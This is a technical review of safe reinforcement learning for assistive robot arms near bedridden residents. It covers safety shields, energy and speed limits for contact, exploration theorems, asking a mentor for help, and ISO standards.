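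The results are impressive for speed and reliability, but Liu and colleagues did not report how often the arms hit something or pressed too hard. The path avoids obstacles only because the person who demonstrated it did, so nothing in the program makes the robot avoid a hand that has since moved onto the path. In the main experiments, the program also stopped correcting the robot once the robot had completed an episode with fewer than ten corrections, because further correction could hold back learning. A robot beside a resident would then keep exploring without the limit that had kept it near a known path. Liu and colleagues add that one demonstration is too little for a robot to recover from highly varied failures, and contact with a person can go wrong in many ways.

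### Where examples of harm to a person could come from

These four projects recorded violations such as toppled blocks, bumped walls and dropped objects, but no harm to a person. Zhang and colleagues consider detailed data on failures and near misses in contact tasks generally scarce, and researchers can't collect such data by deliberately hitting residents with a robot arm.

Simulation is the easiest source of recorded failures. SafeMimic's risk estimates, learned in simulation, worked on a real robot without further training, and Bahety and colleagues observed that learning such estimates requires a less exact simulation than learning a complete skill. But the simulated scenes have to resemble the real ones, and engineers have to list the kinds of failure in advance. A simulator can calculate how hard and how long a gripper presses on a thigh. Whether that pressure sets off a spasm or a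 dangerous rise in blood pressure depends on the resident's nervous system, which no simulator in these studies included.

To record real forces, an operator could steer the arm into a mannequin fitted with force sensors and lying in the resident's own bed, much as Li and colleagues steered theirs into walls. At their pace, this would take about an hour per task. The recordings could include the arm clamping the mannequin against the mattress or an armrest, which would be far too dangerous to try with a person. However, an ordinary mannequin does not jerk when touched. Its sensors also cannot measure pain, so the engineers would have to learn which forces hurt from injury research or a therapist.

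Engineers can also record violations without any contact. In an additional experiment, Thananjeyan and colleagues marked an invisible zone in the middle of the surgical robot's workspace and counted every entry as a violation. Engineers could place such a zone where the resident's face would be and record the robot's entries while the bed is empty. This suits tasks in which the arm should stay away from the face, but it is less useful for feeding or washing, where the arm has to enter the zone and the danger depends on how it does so.

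Records of near misses would come from the home where the robot works and the resident it serves. A caregiver could mark the moments when the arm came too close, and the robot could log unexpected forces at its wrist. A robot with a frozen policy would produce some of these records during ordinary service, without any exploration. But somebody has to notice a near miss, and a resident without feeling in the legs will not report one there. The records also contain no injuries, so the robot would have to extrapolate from near misses to the slightly worse events that cause harm.

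This approach might not need many recorded failures. In the block task, Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If the smaller set had the same proportion of violations, only about 18 of those steps were violations. But the task was a single scene with a few blocks, and more can go wrong in a home.

Another approach does not use failures as training data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) also describes robots that remember the states from which they have completed a task, and that explore outside those states only while they can probably get back. The theoretical guarantees assume that engineers already know how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action, apart from random variation, but engineers do not know how a resident's body will respond. Even if the robot can get back, its arm may hurt someone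 on the way.

### Why exploration without prior knowledge ends badly

All these methods depend on what somebody knew before practice began. Two theoretical results suggest that this dependence is hard to avoid.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied asymptotically optimal agents. In any world that a computer program could describe, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its position. This standard is undemanding because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there.

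The theorem assumes that the real world does not offer nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction and conclude that the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem applies equally to an injury to the resident.

The proof first shows that such an agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose that, in some situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries a course of action three times and then never again. In some possible world, everything up to now would have looked the same, but a fourth try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent misses out on that reward every time the situation recurs, so it does not become optimal in that world. Since the agent is assumed to become optimal in every possible world,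 it cannot stop after three tries, or after any other number.

As with rare harm over many episodes, if a course of action has at least a fixed chance of causing an injury each time, the chance of never causing one shrinks towards zero as the tries add up. The theorem shows that no order of experiments will avoid the injury as long as the agent tries to rule out every missed opportunity, but it does not predict when the injury will happen.

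Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls towards zero. Its safety therefore depends on the mentor not causing the harm in question.

### How much asking for help can achieve

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can stop asking a mentor for help. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which it never observes. It can still apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. Following advice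 for one situation in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant.

Even so, they first show that if the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps, its chance of catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

To see why, suppose all possible situations lie along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times gets advice about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong action adds little risk, but the agent will take about 450,000 of them, which leaves it roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance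 of avoiding catastrophe.

The outlook is much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn, which technically means a limit on how many arbitrary patterns of behaviour the family can produce. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that asks the mentor at a rate falling towards zero, while its extra risk compared with the mentor also falls towards zero. It limits the number of mistakes by scoring each candidate rule against the mentor's answers. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the action it is about to take, which limits the damage from each mistake. Together, these two limits keep the total risk small.

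The guarantee is slow to take effect when a situation is complicated. If ten numbers describe the situation, which is not many for an arm with six or seven joints and a person beside it, then after a million steps (about 28 hours at ten actions a second) the formulas give about 720,000 questions and an extra risk of about 0.5. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. They are also upper limits, so a real robot might do much better, but the theorem alone is not enough to show that a caregiver could safely leave the room.

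The assumption about similar situations is also doubtful for a resident. It holds only if the description of the situation includes everything that matters to safety. If the description leaves out a new pressure sore or a stiffer neck, two mornings can look identical to the robot even though the usual movement is safe on only one. Residents who can speak could answer some of the questions themselves, and may know better than a caregiver what feels wrong. But the arm has to be able to wait safely for an answer, and the mathematical model treats answers as immediate.

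In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the positive result to agents that must also earn reward and whose mistakes can permanently change their situation. To show why such agents need help, they describe one that faces two untried actions. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without more information.

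### The reply from prior knowledge

A robot engineer can fairly object that these are worst cases. A home robot can ignore the possibility that its fourth attempt to reach across the pillow would bring endless reward. It can settle for a decent route from the left and never find out whether another was slightly better. One researcher behind the 2020 theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it to find out.

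Cohen and colleagues make the same point with a calculation. Their agent can choose an action that always earns half a point, or test another that may start earning a full point at some unknown time and earns nothing until then. The agent initially assumes a 50% chance that the second action will never earn anything. If it tests that action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action never will, and another test is no longer worth giving up the half point. An agent with reasonable prior beliefs can therefore stop exploring. It is then no longer guaranteed to become optimal, but that is a small loss if the alternative is injuring someone.

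The negative result about asking for help also depends on a world where the right action can change arbitrarily from one small set of situations to the next. Much of the physical world is more regular. For example, if pressing harder on a cheek is dangerous at one angle, it is usually dangerous at a slightly different angle.

Prior knowledge can also support guarantees. Plaut and colleagues describe two common assumptions in constrained reinforcement learning. Some researchers assume that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe, while others assume that it knows one completely safe policy and that somebody periodically resets the agent. For a home robot, the engineers might specify that the gripper must never come near a person's eyes, or have a safety shield enforce that rule. They might also specify a safe fallback, such as holding the arm still.

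These guarantees hold only if the knowledge is right. Holding still is safe when the arm is well away from the resident, but not when it is pressing on a leg that has no feeling. An arm that stops just above the resident's lap may still injure the resident's hand if a spasm throws it against the arm.

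## A safety shield that stops the arm before it can touch anyone

A safety shield is a separate program that checks each action a robot proposes and replaces any it cannot verify as safe, usually with a command to stop the arm. Unlike a limit on average harm, a shield is supposed to prevent harm in every episode, including the first, which a resident would need if the robot practises at the bedside.

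### Planning for the worst case

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Before learning starts, engineers have to supply a rule, written in formal logic, that the system must never break, and a simplified model of everything the surroundings might do.

One example of a shield protects a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. To reduce wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The learner looks for the most energy-efficient way to run the tank, which must never overflow or run dry. A monitor that closed the valve at 99 litres would sometimes be too late, because the valve might have to stay open for another two seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres,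 since three seconds of the fastest inflow would take a tank at 94 litres to 100.

A program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the shield and the robot's surroundings. At each turn, the surroundings can change in any way the model permits, and the shield allows only actions that leave it able to keep the rule whatever happens next. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or let the learner choose and replace any action that isn't permitted.

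In both versions the proof does not depend on what the learner has learned, so it still holds as the policy changes during on-site practice. But the shield has to stay on after practice ends, because the policy may still produce unsafe actions that the shield has been correcting.

The proof holds only if the surroundings behave as the model allows. If something happens that the model excludes, the game counts as won, but the guarantee no longer holds. A burst pipe might be such an event for the tank. A home robot's model has to cover everything the resident's body might do.

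Researchers are still developing this logic-based kind of shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates shielding for small grid worlds, including one where an agent on slippery ground has to avoid lava. But a robot arm and the person next to it both move continuously, so a program cannot list every situation.

### Checking the arm every four milliseconds

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield for this harder case and tested it in simulation. Their six-jointed arm stands on a worktable, where a person comes to do a job. Every 200 milliseconds the policy proposes a new goal, which can turn each joint by up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). A person can move a long way in 200 milliseconds, so the shield runs its own check every 4 milliseconds:

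1. It takes the next short piece of the arm's path towards the goal.
2. It adds a braking path, along which the arm would come to a full stop from there. The braking path follows the same route but brakes as hard as the motors allow.
3. It calculates the person's reachable set, meaning all the space that any part of the body could occupy before the arm had stopped. For this it assumes that every joint of the body can move at up to 2 metres a second in any direction.
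4. It checks whether the arm could enter that space before it stops. Both the arm and the body are represented by capsules, cylinders with rounded ends, which a computer can compare quickly. The whole check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop.
5. If the arm stays clear, it moves on. If not, it follows the braking path that passed the previous check.

With the paper's settings, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians a second takes about 0.23 seconds to stop, and a person's hand moving at 2 metres a second covers about 45 centimetres in that time. If the joint turns at half that speed, it stops in about 0.13 seconds and the hand covers about 25 centimetres. A slow arm can therefore work closer to a person than a fast one. The shield also has to allow for the distance the arm travels while braking.

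The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some moment it has a verified braking path. If the next check succeeds, the arm moves a little and has a new verified braking path. If the check fails, the arm uses the old one to stop. Either way, it has a verified way to stop at the next moment, and the same reasoning then applies again. The arm will therefore be at rest before a person can reach it, whatever actions the policy proposes, including the random ones at the start of training.

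### Two simulated experiments

Thumm and Althoff trained the same learner with and without the shield. In the first experiment, the goals were random. In the second, the person stood on the shortest route to the goal, so the arm had to go around them or wait.

| | Without the shield | With the shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random goals: dangerous collisions | About 20% of episodes | None |
| Random goals: success by the end | About 65% | About 65% |
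| Person in the way: dangerous collisions | Nearly every episode in the first half of training, about 25% in the second | None |
| Person in the way: reaching the goal | Did not learn to get past the person | Learned to go round |

Each training run had 6,000 episodes, or up to 33 hours of robot time. By the rule of three, 6,000 episodes without a dangerous collision would rule out only rates above about one collision per 2,000 episodes. The proof gives a much stronger guarantee, as long as its assumptions hold.

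On random goals, the robot learned slightly faster without the shield but ended at about the same success rate with or without it. When the person was in the way, the shield helped the robot learn. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm rarely got far enough to discover a way around the person, while the shielded arm stopped and could then try something else.

With random goals, the shielded arm ran out of time in about 25% of all episodes, mostly because the person was blocking the way. The simulated person eventually walks away from the table, and in the second experiment the arm could wait for that. But a resident in bed won't walk away, so if the glasses are on the far side of the pillow, a shielded arm that can't find another route will wait until a caregiver comes.

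The other 10% or so of episodes ended when the person walked into the arm after it had stopped. Thumm and Althoff call these safe collisions.

### Blankets and spasms

The proof assumes that the shield knows the position of every joint in the person's body to within a fixed error. The simulation supplied these positions. For a real workplace, Thumm and Althoff suggest a motion capture system, which uses cameras to follow a person's movements. But residents spend much of their time under bedclothes, where a camera can't see their hands.

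One remedy would be to treat the whole surface of the bedding as if it were the body. The body is underneath, so an arm that keeps off the bedding also keeps off the resident. But a hand might come out anywhere along the edge, and the shield would have to allow for it coming out at 2 metres a second, so the arm could hardly move near the bed. Thumm and Althoff similarly expect that their shield would work with light curtains, rows of beams that detect when somebody crosses a line, but that the robot would have to be more cautious.

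The shield must also account for delay. If the cameras and software take 50 milliseconds to locate a hand moving at 2 metres a second, the hand will have moved another 10 centimetres by then. Engineers can enlarge the reachable set to cover this distance if they know the longest possible delay.

Spasms are less of a problem for this shield than for a robot that tries to predict what the resident will do. The shield allows for every movement below the speed limit rather than forecasting one, so it covers a sudden jerk of the resident's arm as fully as a deliberate reach. *X-Safe* (2026), a safeguard that engineers can move from one robot arm to another without retraining, offers probabilistic guarantees only where the surroundings barely move, a condition that a spasm would break even if the resident were asleep.

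The speed limit itself is less certain. It comes from an international standard on how fast parts of the body approach machinery, but a later paper on the same kind of shield, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), takes a lower limit of 1.6 metres a second from the same standard. Neither paper reports how fast a limb moves in a spasm. If a spasm threw a hand at 2.5 metres a second, the hand would travel 56 centimetres instead of the 45 the shield allows for, and it might meet the robot arm while the arm was still moving. A therapist or engineer could measure a resident's spasms and set the limit accordingly, though the worst spasm may not occur during the measurement.

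Thumm and Althoff also used only one recording of human movement, in which a person walks up to the table and uses a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 centimetres and the starting time by up to a second. The safety proof covers all movements below the speed limit, but the experiment doesn't show how much a robot can learn beside somebody who moves differently. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) later provided eight simulated tasks with 8 to 15 recorded movements each, but these too are mostly work movements, such as lifting and hammering.

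### When a stopped arm is not safe

Counting a stopped robot as safe follows the ISO standard for industrial robots, and it makes sense for workers. A worker who bumps into a motionless arm has usually seen it, is moving at their own pace and can step back. The person in the simulation was played back from a recording and could not react, much like a resident having a spasm. Roughly one episode in ten ended with the person walking into the arm. The rate beside a bed could be much lower or higher, but the shield would still count none of these collisions as dangerous.

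Suppose the arm has come to rest against the resident's thigh, perhaps because a spasm moved the leg under it. Unlike a worker, the resident can't pull away and may not feel the pressure. The shield may make things worse, because it approves a movement only if the arm's capsules stay clear of the body's capsules throughout. If they already overlap, every movement fails the check, including one that would lift the arm off the leg, so the arm stays there until somebody comes.

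The first step of the induction may therefore not hold for a resident, because each cycle leads safely to a stop but the stop itself may be harmful. Hard braking is also risky when the arm is carrying something. In the paper's settings, the joints brake five times as hard as they accelerate in normal movement, so an arm carrying hot tea could avoid the resident's hand but still throw the tea over it.

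Engineers could require the arm to stop well clear of the body and to move away if the body comes closer. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024). They accept a resting arm as safe only where nothing else is moving. Instead of braking, their robot uses a backup policy, learned in advance, to dodge obstacles such as balls thrown at it. Before each action, a program simulates the robot taking that action and then dodging. If the simulation ends in a collision, the robot dodges straight away.

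This way, the robot doesn't have to rely on stopping, but the guarantee is weaker. Kiemel and colleagues point out that a collision can still happen if the robot starts in a bad position, if the simulation doesn't look far enough ahead, or if the obstacle moves unpredictably. When the next ball comes from a random direction, as when a person has a spasm, the program can only estimate the probability of a collision, and somebody would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

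*FAITH* (2026) goes further and has the robot choose the least harmful action when no safe one is left. In a walking task, a humanoid with this learned filter kept clear of boxes representing a person, with a safety rate of 99.95%. When pushed hard, it gave up its balance and fell away from the boxes, which is much better than freezing on top of someone. But if the same rate applied to a resident's requests, a robot handling ten a day would fail to keep clear about once every 200 days.

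### Tasks that need touch

A shield that stops the arm before any contact also prevents it from feeding, wiping or dressing anyone. Thumm and colleagues report that robots with such shields can keep working with a person about 20 centimetres away. A spoon that stops 20 centimetres from the mouth is a small nuisance for someone who can lean forward, but a resident who can't lean forward can't eat from it. The shield would also prevent the arm from scratching an itch or putting on someone's glasses, two tasks for which people with ALS already use their robotic arms.

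Thumm, Trost and Althoff, who designed the shield, call stopping before contact too restrictive even for handing over an object. Their group's later SARA shield permits contact below a set energy. That is a different kind of guarantee, because it depends on how much force a particular person's body can take.

A shielded arm could still practise useful tasks, such as clearing a table, loading a dishwasher or opening drawers, while the resident is in the room. At a kitchen counter two metres from the wheelchair, the shield would seldom need to intervene. The arm could in principle also fetch a drink and set it down within reach, although a resident who cannot pick up the cup would gain little from that. The shield is harder to use with an arm mounted on the wheelchair, because the resident's hands and head are always nearby.

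### When the robot has to learn its own dynamics

Thumm and Althoff's shield relies on a known model of how the arm moves and brakes. This is realistic for an industrial arm, but less so for one that is worn, cheap or holding an unfamiliar load. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) let the robot learn its dynamics with a Gaussian process while it practises. This statistical model predicts the result of an action from similar earlier ones and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

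Before each action, the shield predicts where the system would probably end up if it took that action and then handed control to a simple backup controller. The range of predicted positions usually widens where the model has little data. If the whole range stays within the safety limits and ends in a zone where the backup controller can hold the system indefinitely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

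The resulting guarantee is a probability, and the risks add up:

chance of leaving the safe region ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T,

where ε is the tolerance at each of T steps. Many of the experiments used a tolerance of one in 100,000. At ten steps a second, an hour of practice has 36,000 steps, so the formula guarantees only that the chance of a violation in that hour is at most 36%. The true chance may be far lower, and engineers can choose a smaller tolerance without slowing down the calculation. But the shield then has to be surer of each action, so it will tend to intervene more often.

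Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering past an obstacle. By the end of training it kept within the safety limits on all ten, while at least one of two constrained learning methods broke them on nine. Three of the details are less encouraging for a bedside robot:

- The shield allowed some violations early in training, before the model had enough data. Beside a resident, these would come in the first days of practice.
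- Engineers had to supply the backup controller and its zone in advance. For a simulated hopping robot the zone was so small that the shield overrode the learner at every single step. The robot stayed upright but never got to act on its own policy.
- The method can handle moving obstacles only if their dynamics are known. Learning how an unfamiliar obstacle moves is still an open problem, and a resident's body is an obstacle of just that kind.

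Other recent filters have a similar weakness. In *SAGE* (2026), which simulates robots carrying loads together, adding a safety filter cut the number of steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but task success fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. Better training raised success to 71.0% and cut collisions to 0.5 per thousand. Some collisions remained because the filter's guarantee covers only what its predictor forecasts, and the forecasts can be wrong.

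### Shields on real arms

In 2022 Thumm and Althoff planned to move on to real robots. Since then researchers have run learned policies on real arms near people, and have let a real arm learn under safety constraints. No published experiment appears to have had a shielded arm learn by trial and error beside a person.

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this setting. The robot learned in simulation to take small objects from a person's palm. The researchers then froze the policy, added a shield that limits the arm's kinetic energy, and tested both on a real arm in 360 handovers with 12 people. Contact forces stayed low. But the robot had finished exploring before the trials with people began, and the participants could have pulled their hands away.

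In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a mobile robot delivered a cup of water to someone who was looking at a phone. When the person reached for an orange, the robot moved out of the way and kept the cup upright. This controller, too, had finished learning before the test with the person.

The best example of learning on a real robot is an arm that plays air hockey. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) changed the set of available actions so that every action the learner can choose respects the constraints and needs no correction afterwards. The arm kept improving its play on a real table without breaking its safety limits. The team describes this as the first time their method had safely refined a policy on a real robot in such a task, and notes that most researchers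 train in a simulator and then leave the policy unchanged. The method needs a good model of the robot and of the constraints. Both are much easier to write down for an air hockey table, which is flat and stays in place, than for a bed with somebody in it.

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, combined learned control with a simpler safety system. They ran two arms without a fence on a motor production line for just over five hours. A laser scanner monitored the surroundings, and the arms slowed when a worker came near and stopped if the worker came closer. The arms had learned mainly from human demonstrations, with some corrections, and did not explore during the run. Workers came by every 12 to 15 minutes and then left, so the stops caused little delay. In a home, the resident is always there and could interrupt the arm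 more often.

The general models that now attempt housework are harder to make safe. *CarryOn* (2026), a system for home assistance, adds a shield that checks the geometry of each movement. In simulated tabletop tasks with one such model, it reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 42.0% under an earlier safety layer to 17.2%. With another model, the share fell from 44.8% to 26.1%. Only about 14% of episodes ended in success without any violation. These shields are useful, but they lack the kind of proof that Thumm and Althoff offered, and violations in one of every four to six episodes are far too many near a resident.

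A first real trial of shielded practice could start with a volunteer who can step away, which is an easier case than working around a resident. The arm might practise at a counter while the volunteer sits, reaches and walks nearby. The researchers could record how often the shield stops the arm, how often the volunteer touches the arm after it has stopped, and whether the tracking system ever loses track of the volunteer's hands.

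## Limits on speed and force when the arm may touch the body

For tasks that need touch, the arm can move slowly enough that contact is unlikely to injure the resident, instead of stopping short. SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues built on the earlier stopping shield, allows such contact. The arm still needs a verified braking path, but it may touch the body if its energy stays below the limit for that body part.

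### Clamping and free contact

A knock does more harm when the body part can't move away. If a robot arm bumps a hand hanging in the air, the hand swings back and the contact soon ends (free contact). If the hand is lying on a table, the arm squeezes it against the wood (clamping contact). Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which safe contact forces were up to 20 times higher for free contact than for clamping.

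The force peaks in roughly the first half second of contact, as the moving arm gives up its energy. After that, a clamped body part can remain under steady pressure for as long as the arm stays in place. In free contact, this lasting pressure is negligible. SARA shield limits only the initial impact and needs a separate program to relieve any pressure that follows.

About 167 times a second on the test robot, the shield calculates where the arm and each part of the person's body could be before the arm has stopped. If the two could meet, it treats the contact as clamping unless it can rule that out. To rule out clamping against a table, at least one of these has to be true:

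- The body part cannot reach the table in the time available.
- The gap between the arm and the table stays wider than the body part. The shield takes its body sizes from a German standard, using the measurement that 95% of people do not exceed.
- No part of the arm is moving towards the table. Checking only the nearest point would not be enough, because the gripper can be rising while another part of the arm swings down.

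The shield makes similar checks for clamping between two parts of the arm. If both of a person's hands could end up between the arm and the table, the shield adds their thicknesses together and applies the lower of their two limits.

The shield then compares the arm's energy with the limit for that body part and kind of contact. If the next movement would exceed the limit, the arm starts to brake. It can continue once it is slow enough, so it often only slows down where the earlier shield would have stopped it.

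### From energy to speed

An arm with effective mass m and speed v has kinetic energy E = ½mv², so the highest speed within a limit E is

v = √(2E/m).

The effective mass is the mass with which the arm acts at the point of contact, and it varies with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Thumm and colleagues calculated 4.26 kilograms for one of their tests, and the table uses that figure to convert some of their energy limits into speeds.

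| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed at 4.26 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge, any body part, clamped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Blunt, face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge, chest, free | 0.2 J | 0.31 m/s |
| Blunt, hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt, chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Wedge, forearm, free | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |

ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, has a simpler rule. In its reduced-speed mode, any contact with a blunt robot counts as safe below 0.25 metres a second. At that speed, this arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, about a fifth more than the limit for the face and over six times the limit for a clamped edge. A single speed limit for all robots is therefore too crude for work around the head.

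The last row allows a wedge more energy than the 1.3 joules allowed for a blunt contact with the forearm because the two limits guard against different harms. The blunt limits come from ISO and are meant to prevent pain, while the limits for free contact with a wedge come from tests of skin damage. An arm could therefore stay within the wedge limit and still deliver a blow that most people would find painful. If it lands on a part of the body below a spinal cord injury, such a blow can be dangerous even if the resident feels nothing.

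### What the tests covered

To see how much the shield slows a robot down, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They replayed the 30 recordings in a simulation in which the arm moved between two places on the same table. With SARA shield and a blunt tool, the arm covered 92.6% of the distance it would have covered with no shield. It covered 59.2% with a shield that stops it just before contact, and 38.5% when it always stayed below 0.25 metres a second. In a trial with a real arm and a person working beside it, the arm covered 93.7% with SARA shield and 55.9% with the shield that stops it before contact.

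When the shield treated every possible contact as clamping, the figure was 82.3%. This is more relevant to someone lying in bed, although a resident who never leaves the arm's reach would probably slow the arm further. The limits for blunt contact are the same for clamping and free contact, so they don't explain why telling the two apart helped with a blunt tool.

Two more tests checked whether the arm kept to its limits. In the first, the arm struck a certified force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 impacts exceeded the permitted force. The researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the test did not cover the tracking.

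To test free contact, the researchers had the arm hit a pendulum and calculated the energy of the blow from how high the pendulum swung. At a limit of 0.1 joules, for example, a 1.1-kilogram pendulum should rise by no more than 9 millimetres. They tested five limits, from 0.1 to 0.7 joules, with pendulums of up to 6.1 kilograms. The energy stayed within the limit in all 145 collisions.

These tests are good evidence that the shield controls the arm's energy, but they don't show whether the limits protect a particular person. The arm also followed a set route and was not learning, though in principle that makes no difference to this shield or the earlier one.

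### A head on a pillow

A worker's head is usually free to move, but a resident's often rests on a pillow or against a headrest, so an arm coming from the front would press it against whatever is behind. The shield would classify this as clamping if the pillow is on its map of the surroundings. That classification lowers the robot's energy limit near the face from 0.11 to 0.02 joules when it is holding anything with an edge.

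The stricter limit delays a single movement only slightly. A head measures roughly 20 centimetres from front to back, so clamping becomes a danger when the arm is about that far from the pillow. At 0.10 metres a second, the last 20 centimetres take two seconds. A resident who wants a drink can easily wait that long, but washing or dressing, which take many such movements, would become noticeably slower.

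If bedclothes keep the cameras from seeing where each part of the body is, the robot can still work near the bed by applying its strictest speed limit everywhere in that area.

The map is harder to get right in a home. Thumm and colleagues assume that engineers know the position of everything that could trap a person, and represent these things as fixed, rigid objects such as walls and tables. In a bedroom, the mattress goes up and down and the pillow moves several times a night. A wheelchair's headrest and armrests move with it. A robot using an outdated map could mistake clamping for free contact and move too fast.

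More seriously, the guarantee assumes that the person does not actively move into a hurtful contact, which a spasm can make them do. ISO gives the effective mass of a hand as 0.6 kilograms, so a hand thrown at 1.6 metres a second carries about 0.77 joules, well above the limit of 0.49, even if the arm is standing still. The same hand could hit a bed rail just as hard, and households pad the rail for this reason. Padding the arm would help too, but the arm, unlike a rail, also leans over the resident while practising new movements.

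### When the arm stops and keeps pressing

Suppose the arm touches the resident's cheek at a permitted speed and stops, leaving the head wedged between the gripper and the pillow. Most people would turn their head away. If the resident can't, staying in place may prolong the harm, so the arm needs to withdraw.

The earlier shield would block this withdrawal, but SARA shield can approve a slow movement even while the arm and body overlap, and a movement away from the pillow doesn't count as clamping against it. SARA shield only checks movements, so another program has to detect the pressure and command the retreat.

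In the force tests, that program used a sensor at the end of the arm and reacted within 100 milliseconds. Such a sensor would not detect the robot's elbow pressing on a thigh. Thumm and colleagues point to methods that estimate contact forces from the motors, which can cover more of the arm. Pulling the arm back is also risky, since the gripper may have caught a sleeve or some hair. The safest retreat is probably short and slow, followed by a call to the caregiver.

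A power failure would leave the arm unable to withdraw. The draft revision of ISO's standard for service robots has a clause on moving a robot in an emergency. Someone other than the resident would have to move it.

### Whose pain and whose skin

The limits for blunt contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. It drew on a University of Mainz study in which 100 healthy adults reported when rising pressure began to hurt. According to Thumm and colleagues, later experiments seem to confirm ISO's limits for blunt clamping, although the results vary widely.

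Because researchers can't cut volunteers to find out when an edge breaks the skin, Thumm and colleagues took their limits for sharp contact mainly from tests on substitutes for the human hand. They assumed that human skin behaves like the skin of dew claws, the small rear toes of animals such as pigs. The chest and upper-arm limits depend on the same assumption. One of the studies using hand substitutes found ISO's clamping limits too high to prevent skin damage from sharp objects.

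There seem to be no comparable limits for people with fragile skin, brittle bones or no feeling in part of the body. Each of these undermines the existing limits in a different way. Pain normally starts well before a healthy bone breaks, so a limit based on pain leaves a wide margin. Bones lose mineral below a spinal cord injury, which narrows that margin by an unknown amount. Wasted muscle may matter as well. ISO converts energy into peak force with the formula

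F = √(2KE),

where K is the stiffness of the body part. If a limb with little flesh over the bone is twice as stiff as the reference value, the same energy produces a peak force 41% higher.

For a resident who cannot feel the arm, the main danger is prolonged pressure. A volunteer can report pain and would ordinarily shift position within minutes, but the resident may lie against the arm for an hour. The limits also do not account for repeated contact. A touch that is harmless once might chafe or bruise thin skin if the robot repeats it over several hundred practice episodes.

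Engineers can make up for some of this by slowing the arm. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, so an arm approaching the face at 0.11 metres a second carries only about 0.03 joules. A therapist could also mark places the arm should not touch, such as a pressure sore. These are sensible precautions, but without data on such residents nobody can say how large the safety margin is.

### What the standards ask of a home robot

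The standard that sets numerical limits on speed and force is not meant for homes. The Robot Report describes how the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed ISO/TS 15066. The scope of the revision's first part excludes places where the public or non-working adults have access, and gives service robots as an example (ISO, 2025).

The standard for homes is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers servant robots that move around the house, among others, and calls for safe design, protective measures and proper instructions. But ISO acknowledged at the time that there were no exhaustive and internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts.

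ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the 2014 edition, has sections on collisions, physical contact, force control and autonomous decisions. Its annexes give example tests for braking distance and for boarding a lift, but none for contact with a body. Like the 2014 edition, the draft excludes medical devices, so a manufacturer who sells an arm as a medical device needs other guidance.

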